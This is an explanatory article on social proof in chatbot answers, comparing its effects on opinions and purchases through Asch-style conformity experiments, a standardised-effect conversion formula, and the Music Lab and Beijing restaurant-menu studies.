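# Social proof in chatbot answers and its effects on opinions and purchases

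## What social proof is and how its effects are compared

Social proof is information that many other people chose or believe something, which a person takes as a reason to do the same. Shops have long provided it through bestseller tables and star ratings, and chatbots now provide it in conversation. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a novel to take on holiday and is told that "most readers loved this book". Later the same person asks about a proposed tax on sugary drinks and is told that "most people support this policy". In both cases, the user cannot see the people being described. Should we expect the second statement to change the user's opinion of the tax as much as the first changes the choice of novel?

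### Why people follow others

The term comes from Robert Cialdini, a social psychologist at Arizona State University, who lists social proof among six principles of persuasion, along with liking, reciprocity, consistency, authority and scarcity. Cialdini (2001), in *Harnessing the Science of Persuasion*, illustrates it with a charity drive in Columbia, South Carolina. Researchers went door to door with a list of neighbours who had already given, and the longer the list, the more likely residents were to donate. The effect also depends on whose behaviour people learn about. In a 1960s experiment, New Yorkers were highly likely to try to return a lost wallet when they learned that another New Yorker had already tried, but learning that a foreigner had tried made no difference. W. P. Carey School's *The gentle science of persuasion, part three* (2007) describes Cialdini's hotel study, in which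 a sign telling guests that most people who had stayed in the room recycled their linens worked much better than other signs.

All of these people gave, returned or reused something, but nobody asked whether they had changed their minds about charity or the environment. The phrase "most readers" is also a fairly weak example of social proof by Cialdini's standards, because it refers to many people without indicating that they resemble the user.

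Social proof is information about what others say or do, and it may lead to conformity, a shift in a person's answer, choice or opinion towards that of a group. A diner who wanted fish but orders steak after three friends order steak has conformed. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard reworked Solomon Asch's experiments on group pressure and separated two motives for conforming, either of which could explain the diner's choice. Informational influence means accepting what others say or do as evidence about reality, as when a tourist picks the full restaurant over the empty one next door because the locals presumably know the food. Normative influence means going along with what others expect, to win acceptance or avoid disapproval, as when a new employee praises the office's favourite café to fit in.

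A chatbot user usually reads alone, with no group present to approve or disapprove. That should weaken normative influence, though perhaps not remove it, because Deutsch and Gerard allowed that the expectations a person conforms to can be their own. If the influence is mainly informational, there is reason to expect a smaller effect on opinions about a tax than on the choice of a novel. When most readers loved a novel, that is close to direct evidence that the next reader will enjoy it. Majority support for a tax is evidence that the tax is popular, but only indirectly evidence that it would improve anyone's health or fall fairly on the poor. The effect on policy opinions need not be zero, since someone who knows little about taxes might still reasonably rely on the majority.

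Conformity can also be divided into public compliance and private acceptance. Public compliance is saying what the group says without believing it, like a juror who votes guilty with the other eleven but still has doubts. Private acceptance is coming to believe it, like a juror who would give the same verdict to a friend a month later. (Psychologists also use "compliance" to mean saying yes to a request.) The psychologist Herbert Kelman drew the distinction a few years after Asch's work, and *The effects of social feedback on private opinions* describes private acceptance in Kelman's sense as the more general and enduring change. According to Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity*, researchers think that compliance arises mainly from normative influence and acceptance mainly from informational influence.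 Researchers usually tell the two apart by comparing the answers people give in front of the group with those they give in private. A survey answer at the end of a chatbot experiment falls between public and private, since no group hears it but the participant knows that a researcher will read it.

A perceived norm is what a person thinks most others do or believe, as distinct from the person's own view. For example, a student who drinks little may be convinced that most other students drink heavily. *Social Influence* (Cialdini and Goldstein, 2004) divides norms into descriptive norms, about what people typically do ("most readers bought the sequel"), and injunctive norms, about what people typically approve of ("most people think littering is wrong"). A sentence like "most people support this tax" first affects the perceived norm. A user can read it, conclude that the tax is more popular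 than expected, and still oppose it. An experiment that shows only that users now think a tax is popular therefore doesn't show whether their own opinions of it changed.

### Four forms in a chatbot's answer

The most commercial form of social proof is a popularity figure or label for a product. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says that hundreds of millions of people use the chatbot to find, understand and compare products. Some of the product images that ChatGPT displays carry labels such as "Most popular". According to OpenAI's help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, ChatGPT generates these labels from whatever information the model has, and they are neither guarantees nor verified statements. The "Budget-friendly" label, for example, might mean that reviewers often mention good value, whatever the price. A shopper might read "Most popular" as a sales ranking, but the label may not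 be based on any count of sales.

A chatbot can also make a claim about majority opinion, as in the sentence about the sugar tax. Such a claim describes what people think rather than what they have done, and the user can't inspect those opinions the way a shopper can scroll through reviews. Good polls exist for some policies, but for many others the chatbot would have to guess.

Claims about expert agreement ("most economists oppose this tax") combine social proof with authority, which Cialdini treats as a separate principle. He cites research in which a single expert-opinion story in the *New York Times* was associated with a 2% shift in national opinion, and an expert's view on national television with a shift of up to 4%. One expert can therefore have this effect without a crowd. When a chatbot reports that most economists agree, an experimenter who wants to measure the effect of their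 number has to compare that claim with the opinion of one economist.

In the remaining form of social proof, several chatbots or robots in the conversation give the same answer one after another, so the user meets the crowd directly instead of hearing about it. Deutsch and Gerard noted in a footnote that a person might well find agreement among three uncertain judges more reliable than one judge's word. That reasoning holds if the judges make their mistakes independently. Three copies of one model share their training and most of their errors, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond a single answer, but a user may not know that they are copies.

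A chatbot that only gives its own view ("I think the tax is a good idea") is not offering social proof, because the statement contains no information about other people. It may still persuade through its arguments or through the user's trust in the chatbot. A poll showing 30% support would contradict "most people support the tax" but not "I think the tax is a good idea." Users may not always make this distinction. Language models learn from text written by enormous numbers of people, and a user who knows this might take "I think" as a summary of what people think. Experiments can test whether users do so only by asking them what they believe about other people's views.

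Little is known about how often chatbots use social proof without being prompted. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) examined 28 language-model answers about moving from one faith to another, looking for Cialdini's principles in the passages that human raters had marked as influential. It found social proof in 9 answers, authority in 17, and commitment and consistency in 23. The researchers had drawn those answers to check an automatic scoring method, so 9 in 28 is not an estimate for chatbots in general. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) audited five models in everyday conversations where nobody had asked to be persuaded. The models used persuasive techniques anyway, but human responses relied more on techniques that create social influence, such as testimony from non-experts. Together, the two studies suggest that chatbots do appeal to other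 people's choices and views, though probably less readily than to authority or the user's own commitments.

### Putting purchases and opinions on one scale

A purchase is a yes-or-no choice, while an opinion is usually a point on a scale, often from 0 to 100, so effects on the two can't be compared directly. In an invented example, a "Most popular" label raises the share of shoppers who buy a novel from 50% to 60%, and a sentence about majority support raises average agreement with a tax from 55 to 58. The label's 10-point effect means that 10 more shoppers in every hundred buy the novel. The sentence's 3-point effect is a change in an average, which could mean that everyone moved by three points or that one person in ten moved by thirty.

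The usual remedy is to report a standardised effect, which is the change divided by the standard deviation (SD) of the outcome. The SD measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. If opinions of the tax have an SD of 30 points, a shift of 3 points is 3/30, or 0.10 SD.

Purchases have no visible spread to divide by, so the conversion has to assume one. Imagine that every shopper has some inclination to buy the novel, that these inclinations follow the familiar bell curve (the normal distribution) with an SD of 1, and that a shopper buys when the inclination passes a fixed threshold. The label pushes every shopper's inclination up by the same amount, *d*, and some who were just below the threshold now cross it. If *p*0 is the share who buy without the label and *p*1 the share who buy with it, then

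*d* = Φ⁻¹(*p*1) − Φ⁻¹(*p*0)

The function Φ (the Greek letter phi) takes a position on the bell curve, in SDs above or below the average, and gives the share of people below that position. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, takes a share and gives the position. Half of all people lie below the average, so Φ⁻¹(0.50) is 0. Sixty per cent lie below a point about a quarter of an SD above the average, so Φ⁻¹(0.60) is about 0.25.

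The formula follows from the picture. If the threshold is *t*, the share of shoppers above it is Φ(−*t*) without the label, because the curve is symmetrical, and Φ(*d* − *t*) with the label. Applying Φ⁻¹ to these shares gives −*t* and *d* − *t*. Subtracting the first from the second leaves *d*, so *d* can be calculated without knowing the threshold.

The rise from 50% to 60% therefore comes to about 0.25 SD, two and a half times the 0.10 SD shift in opinion. Conversely, a shift of 0.10 SD would raise a 50% share of buyers to about 54%, which may be the easier way to picture a three-point change of opinion.

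The result depends heavily on where the share starts:

| Share who buy, without and with the label | Change in points | Relative change | Standardised effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 10 | +20% | 0.25 SD |
| 20% to 30% | 10 | +50% | 0.32 SD |
| 5% to 15% | 10 | +200% | 0.61 SD |
| 2% to 3% | 1 | +50% | 0.17 SD |

A ten-point rise in the share of people buying is a larger effect when few were buying to begin with. Near the edge of the bell curve, few shoppers are just short of the threshold for buying, so it takes a stronger push to move ten in every hundred across it. The last row shows how marketing figures can make an effect sound larger than it is. If only 2% of visitors were buying, a label that "raises sales by half" has an effect of 0.17 SD, compared with 0.10 SD for a three-point shift in opinion, which is a smaller difference than the wording suggests.

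### What the conversion leaves out

A person's opinion on a topic and their inclination to act on it may be different quantities. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk with British adults about real petitions, while a control group chatted with a model about something neutral. In the second of their two experiments, the persuasive conversations raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points but support for the petition by only 0.15 standard deviations (SD). A rise of 19.7 points converts to at least 0.50 SD, whatever share of the control group signed, so the effect on signing was more than three times the effect on support.

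The experiments tested whole conversations, full of arguments and appeals, and did not isolate social proof. This complicates the comparison between novels and taxes. If popularity cues turn out to move purchases by 0.25 SD and majority claims to move opinions by 0.10 SD, the gap may have little to do with social proof, because other kinds of persuasion can also affect actions more than opinions. No fixed ratio can correct for this, since Hackenburg and colleagues found practically no correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing across the 15 conditions of their first experiment (r = 0.05). Support also rose mostly among people who had not been supporters, and signing mostly among those who had, so the formula's assumption that everybody is pushed equally is a simplification.

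The same behaviour can be measured in more than one way, with different results. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 was better than expert human persuaders at raising donations. Its lead was 6.0 points in the share of people who gave anything and 12.9 points in the average gift among those who gave. A researcher who compares effects on purchases and opinions has to choose between measures like these, and the choice can double the size of the effect.

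Measures that allow only a few answers can also miss social influence. Sowden and colleagues criticise Asch's task because it offered only three possible answers, two of them plainly wrong, so mild influence would not show up in people's choices. Purchases have the same problem at the individual level, because a shopper can become much more inclined to buy and still not buy. The formula can estimate the average change in inclination across a large group, provided the bell curve is about right, but it can't identify which shoppers were influenced.

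Cialdini and Goldstein describe work by Erb and colleagues on how the strength of a person's existing opinion affects their response to a majority view. People with strongly opposed opinions thought less about the message and more about the discomfort of standing apart. Those with moderately opposed opinions were more receptive and tended to treat the majority view as evidence. Those with no opinion, on a subject that mattered little to them, made little effort and favoured the majority view. Someone choosing between two unfamiliar novels is close to the last group, while someone asked about a tax could be in any of the three. Comparing choices between unfamiliar novels with opinions on a long-running political dispute would therefore confound the kind of decision with the strength of the existing opinion.

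Purchases and opinions also differ in their stakes, though neither consistently has the higher stakes. Buying a novel costs money and answering a survey doesn't, so opinions ought to be easier to change. But people soon forget a disappointing novel, while they may have to defend a change in their political views to friends and family.

Timing matters because a sale is final, but an opinion can change back. Someone who buys a novel on Monday has bought it, even if their enthusiasm soon fades. An opinion that rose by three points on Monday may return to its starting level by the end of the month, and only a second measurement would show this. An experimenter who records both on Monday and converts them to standard deviations is therefore comparing a completed purchase with a change in opinion that may be temporary.

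## Asch's line experiments and their repetition with political opinions

Early social psychologists studied the influence of majorities by asking students for their opinions or preferences, telling them some time later what a large group of their peers thought, and asking again. The researchers often invented the majority, but many students moved towards it. A chatbot does much the same thing when it tells a user how most people feel about a tax.

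Solomon Asch, then at Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania, distrusted these results. In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) asked whether the students had really changed their minds or had only given the answers they thought good subjects should give. His own experiments used a question of fact with an obvious answer, so anyone who went along with the group would be clearly wrong.

### The line task

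*Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) gives the full account. Seven to nine male students sat in a classroom, supposedly as volunteers for an eyesight test. All but one were confederates whom Asch had coached. They left the second-to-last chair empty so that the real subject would hear nearly everyone else answer before his turn.

The experimenter stood two cards on the ledge of the blackboard. One showed a single line and the other showed three numbered lines, one of them equal in length to the first. Each student in turn called out a number. There were 18 rounds, and on six of them, including the first two, the confederates answered correctly to earn trust. On the other 12, the critical trials, they all named the same wrong line, which was 0.75 to 1.75 inches too long or too short. Asch had told them not to argue with the subject, stare at him or look surprised.

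For comparison, 37 other students wrote down their answers without knowing anyone else's. Thirty-five of them made no mistakes, and the error rate was 0.7%. Among the 123 students who faced a unanimous group, 36.8% of the answers on critical trials were wrong. That figure is a share of answers, though people often misread it as the share of students who conformed. Of the 123 students, 29 never gave way, half gave way three times or fewer, and 35 gave way on eight or more of the twelve critical trials, including six who did so every time.

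Asch interviewed each subject immediately afterwards. Some had decided that the group must be right and that something was wrong with their eyes. Others had no doubt about what they saw but couldn't bear to stand out. A few seemed not to realise that they had yielded. The first reaction is an example of informational influence and the second of normative influence. Both produced the same wrong answers, so the error rate alone can't distinguish them.

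### Group size, allies and written answers

One opponent had very little effect, with subjects making errors 3.6% of the time. Two opponents raised the figure to 13.6% and three to 31.8%. Adding more opponents made little further difference. Groups of four, six, seven and nine all produced error rates between 35% and 37%, and a group of fifteen produced 31.2%.

A single ally mattered far more than a few extra opponents. When one other person in the room answered correctly, the subject's errors fell to a quarter of their usual level. Errors dropped to 9% even when Asch planted a dissenter who always chose a line worse than the majority's. In another version, the ally answered correctly for six trials and then joined the majority, and the subject's errors jumped to about the level of someone who had been alone from the start.

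Asch also warned eleven students that he would measure the lines with a ruler at the end and show everyone which answers were wrong. They made errors on 36.7% of critical trials, almost exactly the original rate.

In the variation most relevant to chatbots, fourteen students arrived "late" and the experimenter let them write their answers while the others called theirs out. Errors fell to 12.5%, about a third of the original rate, and no student made more than six. Much of the effect in the main experiment therefore seems to have been public compliance. The remaining 12.5% is harder to interpret, because all but one of these students assumed that the experimenter would compare their sheets with the group's answers. Sowden and colleagues raise another problem with such designs. Writing while everyone else speaks sets the subject apart from the group, so errors might have fallen partly because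 he no longer felt he belonged to it.

### Deutsch and Gerard's booths

Deutsch and Gerard avoided that problem. In their anonymous condition, students at New York University sat behind partitions and pressed buttons to answer. Lights on each student's panel appeared to show what three other participants had chosen, but an accomplice controlled the lights. The students believed the others were also answering by button. Other students did the task face to face with three accomplices.

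In the 24 trials where the rest of the group answered wrongly, students made an average of 7.08 errors (about 30%) face to face and 5.92 (about 25%) when they answered anonymously in booths. Anonymity therefore reduced errors by only about a sixth. Deutsch and Gerard concluded that people treat others' judgements as evidence even when there is little pressure to fit in.

The 25% is better treated as an upper limit on informational influence than as an estimate of it, because many of the students hadn't realized that the others couldn't identify their answers, so some normative pressure remained. Each of these two conditions also had only 13 students, so the difference between them is imprecise.

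In a third condition, Deutsch and Gerard kept the booths but told the students that they were a team and that the five most accurate of twenty teams would win theatre tickets. Errors doubled to 12.47, or 52%. Seven of the fifteen students spontaneously mentioned feeling obliged to the others, while nobody in the ordinary booths did. Deutsch and Gerard interpreted this as normative influence, which would mean that such influence can affect people even when nobody can see them. But the prize was for accuracy, so students who wanted to be right for the team's sake may also have relied more on the other three because they all agreed.

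Two other changes affected how much the students relied on the group. When the experimenters removed the lines before anyone answered, face-to-face errors rose from 3.00 to 4.08 per twelve critical trials, which is consistent with people relying on others when they are unsure. Students made fewer errors when they wrote down their own answer before seeing anyone else's. In the booths, errors fell to about 6% when they wrote on ordinary paper. Even a private commitment helped, since errors fell to 16% when they wrote on an erasable pad that nobody else would read.

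### Bond and Smith's meta-analysis

*Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) combined the results of 133 experiments that used the line task, with 4,627 people in 17 countries. On average, 29% of answers on critical trials went with the group, and the figure ranged from 0% to 60%. In strict replications, which used confederates and Asch's exact lines, the average was 25%, well below Asch's 37%.

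The average standardised effect was 0.92 SD. Bond and Smith divided by the SD of the people under pressure because people judging lines alone make almost no errors, so their answers barely vary. By that method, Asch's own result is about 1.1 SD (4.33 extra errors, divided by an SD of about 3.8). The formula for yes-or-no choices in the previous section would turn the same result, a rise from 0.7% to 36.8%, into 2.1 SD. Comparing either number with an opinion shift of 0.10 SD would be misleading without explaining what that number was divided by.

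Conformity in the United States declined steadily from the early 1950s, by an estimated rate of roughly 0.008 SD a year, or about 0.3 SD over four decades. Conformity was also higher in countries whose people put more weight on the group and less on the individual, and these cultural differences predicted the results better than the size of the majority did. Bond and Smith warn against reading this higher conformity as submissiveness, because where people value harmony, agreeing aloud with a group while privately disagreeing may be tactful. This supports the idea that much of what the line task measures is compliance.

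Bond and Smith expected less conformity in experiments where the majority would never learn the subject's answer, but they found no significant difference. Only 14 of the 133 experiments kept the answer private, and they differed from the rest in other ways. The comparisons by Asch and by Deutsch and Gerard are better evidence that privacy reduces conformity because each was made within a single laboratory, although their estimates of the effect's size differ widely.

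### The experiment in Bern

Asch's results might have been specific to 1950s America, and his students lost nothing by answering wrongly. Franzen and Mader (2023) addressed both points in *The power of social influence*, then turned to political opinions. In spring 2021 they recruited 210 people on the campus of the University of Bern, with an average age of 22.6, and analysed the answers of 202. Each participant sat in a row with five confederates and answered fifth out of six. The confederates unanimously gave a wrong answer on six of the ten line comparisons.

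Without a reward, 33% of the answers on those six trials were wrong, ranging from 10% to 47% across comparisons. Franzen and Mader call this a perfect replication of Asch. The result is close to his, but six of their ten comparisons were deliberately difficult and nobody judged them alone, so a few of the errors may have been misjudgments rather than conformity.

The other half of the participants earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer, on top of a fee of 20 francs. Their error rate was 25%, eight points lower than without the reward. That is a modest fall, but the reward was also small, and giving way on all six trials would have cost a student only six francs. Paying for accuracy discourages people from giving answers they know are false, but it gives them no reason to stop following a group they believe is right.

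Franzen and Mader review earlier experiments with monetary rewards, which fit this distinction fairly well. In a 1996 study by Baron and colleagues, a reward roughly halved conformity on an easy eyewitness task and increased it on a hard one. Bhanot and Williamson showed 391 people online the most popular answers to trivia questions, and people followed those answers more often when a correct answer paid more. They had no group in the room to please and used popularity as the best available clue to the right answer.

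FORRT's *Studies of independence and conformity*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, marks both the Bern experiment and a 2019 study from Bosnia and Herzegovina as successful. In the Bosnian study, students followed the majority on 35.4% of critical trials. According to *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity*, 59% of them conformed at least once, compared with 76% of Asch's subjects, and they conformed more when the majority belonged to their own group. SFU's *The Asch-Conformity Experiment* outlines a conceptual replication planned in Vienna.

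### The same pressure on political questions

After judging the lines, the Bern students stayed in their seats and answered five yes-or-no questions about whether various groups in Switzerland should have more power or freedom. The confederates gave one of two sets of answers, chosen at random. In one set, they all said yes to the first question and no to the other four, and in the other they did the reverse.

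| Should they have more power or freedom? | Students saying yes when the group said yes | Students saying yes when the group said no | Gap in points | Standardised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal government | 27% | 3% | 23 | 1.3 SD |
| Trade unions | 72% | 29% | 43 | 1.1 SD |
| Employers' association | 44% | 6% | 38 | 1.4 SD |
| Citizens | 81% | 33% | 48 | 1.3 SD |
| Companies | 46% | 8% | 38 | 1.3 SD |

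The gaps in percentage points come from unrounded shares, and the last column uses the formula from the previous section. The effect on the question about citizens looks twice as large as the effect on the federal government question when measured in percentage points, but the two are about equal in standard deviations because so few students wanted a stronger federal government in either version.

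On average, the answers of students who heard a unanimous yes and those who heard a unanimous no differed by 38 points. Franzen and Mader call this a conformity rate of 38% and find it astonishingly close to their 33% for lines, but the two figures measure different things. People who judge lines alone are nearly always right, so almost all of the 33% is due to the group. Nobody in Bern answered the political questions alone, so the 38 points can't be divided between the influence of the yes groups and that of the no groups. If both had equal influence, each shifted the answers by about 19 points, well short of the effect on lines. If students alone would have answered like those who heard a unanimous no, the yes groups shifted the answers by the full 38 points.

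An older experiment did include people who answered alone. In 1955 Richard Crutchfield asked participants whether a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened. Franzen and Mader report that 19% of those answering alone agreed, against 58% of those who believed that everyone else had agreed. On a question about the most important problem facing the country, 12% of those answering alone chose "subversive activities", against 48% of those under group pressure. These differences of nearly 40 points suggest that people give in to a unanimous group about as readily on political opinions as on judgements of lines, but the evidence is thin, since only 40 people answered alone and 50 under pressure.

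The order of the tasks in Bern also complicates the comparison. Each student reached the political questions after ten rounds with the same five people. Asch had found that subjects tend to keep to whichever course they take early on, so students who had gone along with the group about lines may have carried on out of habit. On the other hand, the group had just been visibly wrong six times, which gave students little reason to trust its political opinions.

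The effect is large whichever correction is right. Half of a typical gap in the table is about 0.65 SD, while the AI conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues tested raised support for petitions by 0.15 SD.

### Did anyone change their mind?

The Bern experiment doesn't show whether the students believed what they said. Afterwards all six people in each session filled in a computer questionnaire in separate rooms, which would have been a natural place to repeat the political questions. The questionnaire covered personality, intelligence, self-esteem and the need for approval, and Franzen and Mader report no second set of political answers. They accurately describe the influence as being on "the utterance of political opinions".

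Two of Asch's subjects who had often yielded to the group on the lines told him they would have acted differently on other matters. One, who had followed the group on every critical trial, said of a political question, "I don't think I would have agreed". The other said that "you get unsure" when your faculties are being tested, but that he would have stood his ground on some other issue. The figures from Bern suggest that many people who expect to hold out wouldn't. A third student said he had marked Dewey on a student ballot, though he preferred Truman, because he thought that Dewey would win and that most people wanted him to. He voted with the majority he expected without changing his own preference. A secret ballot would not have revealed this, so even private answers are imperfect evidence that people have accepted the majority's view.

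Some evidence suggests that people privately accept the group's view rather than just comply with it. Crutchfield's subjects answered anonymously, which should have weakened the motive to comply, but they moved as far as the students in Bern. Mallinson and Hatemi (2018), in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, cite work by Levitan and Verhulst in which political attitudes stayed changed after an encounter with a unanimously opposed group, even without discussion, as private acceptance would predict. In Mallinson and Hatemi's own experiment with 58 people, 38% changed their opinion on a local issue after a face-to-face discussion, compared with 8% of those who only read information against their view. However, people in a discussion hear arguments as well as learn how many others disagree, so not all of the difference is due to conformity.

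Some of the Bern students probably changed their minds, and others probably only said they agreed with the group. The questions were general and moderate, and Franzen and Mader suspect that many students had rarely thought about them. Work by Erb and colleagues suggests that students without a settled view may have adopted the group's answer as their own. Those who had cared about trade unions for years are more likely to have said one thing and thought another. The experiment didn't measure how strongly the students felt, so the proportion of each is unknown.

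### Reading a chatbot's answer alone

Someone who reads on a screen that most people support a tax has no group to face and doesn't have to answer at all. One of Asch's students said he would never have yielded if he hadn't been required to answer. Asch's test with written answers suggests that this difference alone could remove two thirds of the effect, though Deutsch and Gerard's experiment with booths suggests it would remove much less.

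A majority reported by a chatbot also exerts less pressure than the one in Asch's experiment. Asch's subjects heard each person separately judge something they could all see, and these people were fellow students, sometimes friends. A chatbot's user reads one sentence about unnamed strangers and has to trust that they exist. Using several machines as the confederates would recreate part of Asch's setting. Asch also found that a single dissenter removed much of the group's influence, and a chatbot's claim that 70% of people support a tax implies that the other 30% are potential allies for a user who opposes it.

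Disagreement about a tax is also easier to tolerate than disagreement about the length of a line. Asch thought his subjects were so troubled because they could not explain why the others disagreed with them. In politics, people nearly always have an explanation, since the others may have different interests or not know the facts.

Political questions favour the chatbot in one respect, because people can't check the effects of a tax just by looking, as Asch's subjects could with the lines. Asch expected majorities to have more influence where people couldn't check the facts for themselves. Deutsch and Gerard remarked that even a measuring or computing machine could exert informational influence if experience had led people to think it infallible. Their students were protected from influence when they wrote down an answer first, but a user who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar policy before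 forming a view has no such protection.

Asch proposed an experiment closer to what happens with a chatbot. The experimenter would tell the subject how a group had judged the lines, with no group present, and compare the effect with that of a group in the room. Bond and Smith excluded such studies from their meta-analysis, so their average effect of 0.92 SD applies only to people who believed the majority was present.

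## Popularity and purchases in the Music Lab and restaurant menu experiments

Shoppers, too, often learn what most people chose without meeting any of them. The most informative experiments on popularity and choice have used songs, restaurant dishes and hotel towels. Only the diners paid for what they chose, so the song and towel experiments provide only indirect evidence about purchases.

### Eight charts for the same songs

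In late 2004, visitors to a website called Music Lab could listen to 48 songs by obscure bands and download any they liked for free. Salganik, Dodds and Watts describe this experiment in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They wanted to know why hits are so much more successful than other songs and yet so hard to predict. The 14,341 participants were mostly young Americans who came from a website for teenagers.

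One participant in five saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided these people at random among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, and each world counted only its own downloads. Every world began with the same songs and all counts at zero. If a song ranked first in one world and low in another, neither the song nor the kind of people in the audience could explain the difference. The separate worlds let the researchers check whether a hit in one would also be a hit in the others, which nobody can do in a real market because it has only one history.

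The choices of people who saw no counts measured each song's appeal, since other listeners could not have influenced them. This would not have worked with famous bands, because participants would already know they were popular. The researchers therefore excluded any band that had played in more than ten US states or had 30,000 visits to its web page, and two experts in popular music recognised none of the rest. They also asked participants about three similar bands and an invented one called Peter on Fire. About 14% claimed to have heard of Peter on Fire, a higher share than for two of the three real bands.

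In one of the two experiments, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the other, people who could see the counts saw the songs in a single column with the most popular at the top.

Salganik and colleagues measured a song's success by its share of all the downloads in its world. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists also use for incomes. If *m*i is the share of song *i* and there are *S* songs, then

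*G* = Σ|*m*i − *m*j| / 2*S*

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of songs. The coefficient is 0 when every song has the same share and close to 1 when a single song has all the downloads. With 48 songs, the average share is 2.1%. A coefficient of 0.2 means that two songs picked at random differ by about 0.8 percentage points on average. At 0.5 they differ by 2.1 points, which is as much as an average song's entire share.

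Unpredictability is the average gap between a song's shares in two worlds. Some gap would arise by luck even if nobody influenced anyone, so the researchers also repeatedly split the people who saw no counts into two halves and compared the halves. The figures below come from two later papers on the same data, *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) and *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012).

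| Order of songs | Gini, no counts | Gini, counts visible | Gap in share, no counts | Gap in share, counts visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.5 points | 0.8 points |
| Sorted by popularity | 0.20 | 0.45 to 0.56 | 0.4 points | 1.3 points |

Visible download counts made the hits bigger and harder to predict. Both effects were larger when the site sorted the songs by downloads. The most appealing songs still rarely did badly and the least appealing rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Salganik and Watts later repeated the sorted version with 2,930 older and more international participants, and success was about as unequal as before.

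### Trying a song and liking it

These results describe whole markets, but the effect on one person's choice is more useful for a comparison with opinions. When the songs were in random order, people who saw the counts had about a 20% chance of listening to the song that was most popular at the time. People who saw no counts had about an 8% chance of listening to any given song, regardless of its rank. By the formula for yes-or-no choices, a rise from 8% to 20% is an effect of about 0.6 SD.

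When the site sorted the songs, the chance of listening to the top one was almost 50%, which converts to about 1.4 SD. Part of that comes from the song's position on the page. Krumme and colleagues found that even people who saw the column in random order, without counts, clicked more on the songs near the top. A bestseller table also combines the effects of popularity and position, because it usually stands by the door.

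The download counts changed which songs people downloaded but did not make them download more music overall. In the random-order experiment, people downloaded an average of 1.2 songs each with counts and 1.1 without, and in the sorted experiment 1.4 with counts and 1.5 without.

Krumme and colleagues argue that popularity influenced which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after listening to it. To test this, they simulated the experiments. They gave each song the same chance of being downloaded after a listen as it had among people who saw no download counts, and let popularity affect only which songs listeners tried. They tuned only the strength of the popularity signal, and the simulation of the sorted experiment then produced an average Gini coefficient of 0.52, compared with 0.51 in the real experiment.

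Even with a good fit, the counts may have had some influence on how much participants liked the songs. Among the older participants, those who saw the counts downloaded 19% of the songs they listened to, while those who saw none downloaded 14%. Those who saw the counts also gave slightly higher ratings. The counts may have led them to better songs or made the same songs seem better, and it's impossible to tell which from the totals.

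A reader usually pays for a novel before reading it, so buying one resembles choosing a song to listen to. Deciding whether to keep a song after hearing it is closer to forming an opinion. If Krumme and colleagues are right, popularity strongly affected which songs Music Lab participants chose to hear but had little or no effect on their opinions of those songs.

### False download counts

Music Lab's download counts were accurate, but the counts a seller displays may be false. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts reversed the popularity rankings in an experiment with 12,207 participants, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, as people downloaded the supposed hits and neglected the supposed failures. But the market as a whole did not settle into the reversed order, partly because the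 very best songs eventually regained their popularity. People also downloaded fewer songs in total, perhaps because the false counts led them to songs they didn't like.

*Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how such a recovery can happen. Most people may pick the popular option, but if enough others ignore the chart and pick the better one, its count rises. This gives later participants a reason to choose it too, and it may eventually take the lead.

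Music Lab was well suited to this kind of correction because people could download a song only after listening to it, so each download came from someone who wanted to keep the song. Most people who buy a book haven't read it yet, so even those who end up disappointed have helped it up the bestseller list. False popularity could therefore last longer in a bookshop than it did in Music Lab, unless reviews or returned copies corrected it.

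### Restaurant menus in Beijing

In *Observational Learning*, Cai, Chen and Fang (2009) report an experiment with diners who were spending their own money. They ran it in October 2006 at Mei Zhou Dong Po, a Szechuan restaurant chain in Beijing with about 60 hot dishes and many cold ones on the menu. At five branches, they chose tables at random and gave each a plaque naming that branch's five best-selling dishes from the week before. At four other branches, the plaques named five "sample dishes" without mentioning popularity. These were the branch's three bestsellers and two dishes picked at random. The remaining tables in every branch had no plaque.

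The experiment included a list of sample dishes to separate the effect of popularity from the effect of attention. Someone choosing from 60 dishes may order one just because they saw its name on a plaque. If attention were the whole explanation, a list of sample dishes would raise orders as much as a list of bestsellers.

Diners who saw the ranking ordered the top five dishes 13 to 20% more often. At tables without a plaque, the average top-five dish appeared on 16.2% of bills, so the increase was 2.1 to 3.2 percentage points, or 0.08 to 0.12 SD. The lower estimate compares tables during the experiment, and the higher one also adjusts for orders at the same tables the week before.

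Orders of the sample dishes rose by 0.8 points in the simpler comparison and 0.2 points in the adjusted one, and neither rise was statistically significant. Cai and colleagues conclude that the ranking worked mostly because it told diners what others had chosen. This is probably right, although a rise that isn't statistically significant may still not be zero. Subtracting the rise for sample dishes leaves 1.3 to 3.0 points for popularity alone, or roughly 0.05 to 0.12 SD. The subtraction assumes that the two sets of branches were alike, and there were only nine branches.

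Some diners may have suspected that the restaurant had invented the ranking to sell particular dishes, and that suspicion would have weakened the effect. People could have the same doubt when a chatbot calls a novel popular. The restaurants kept the rankings after the experiment ended.

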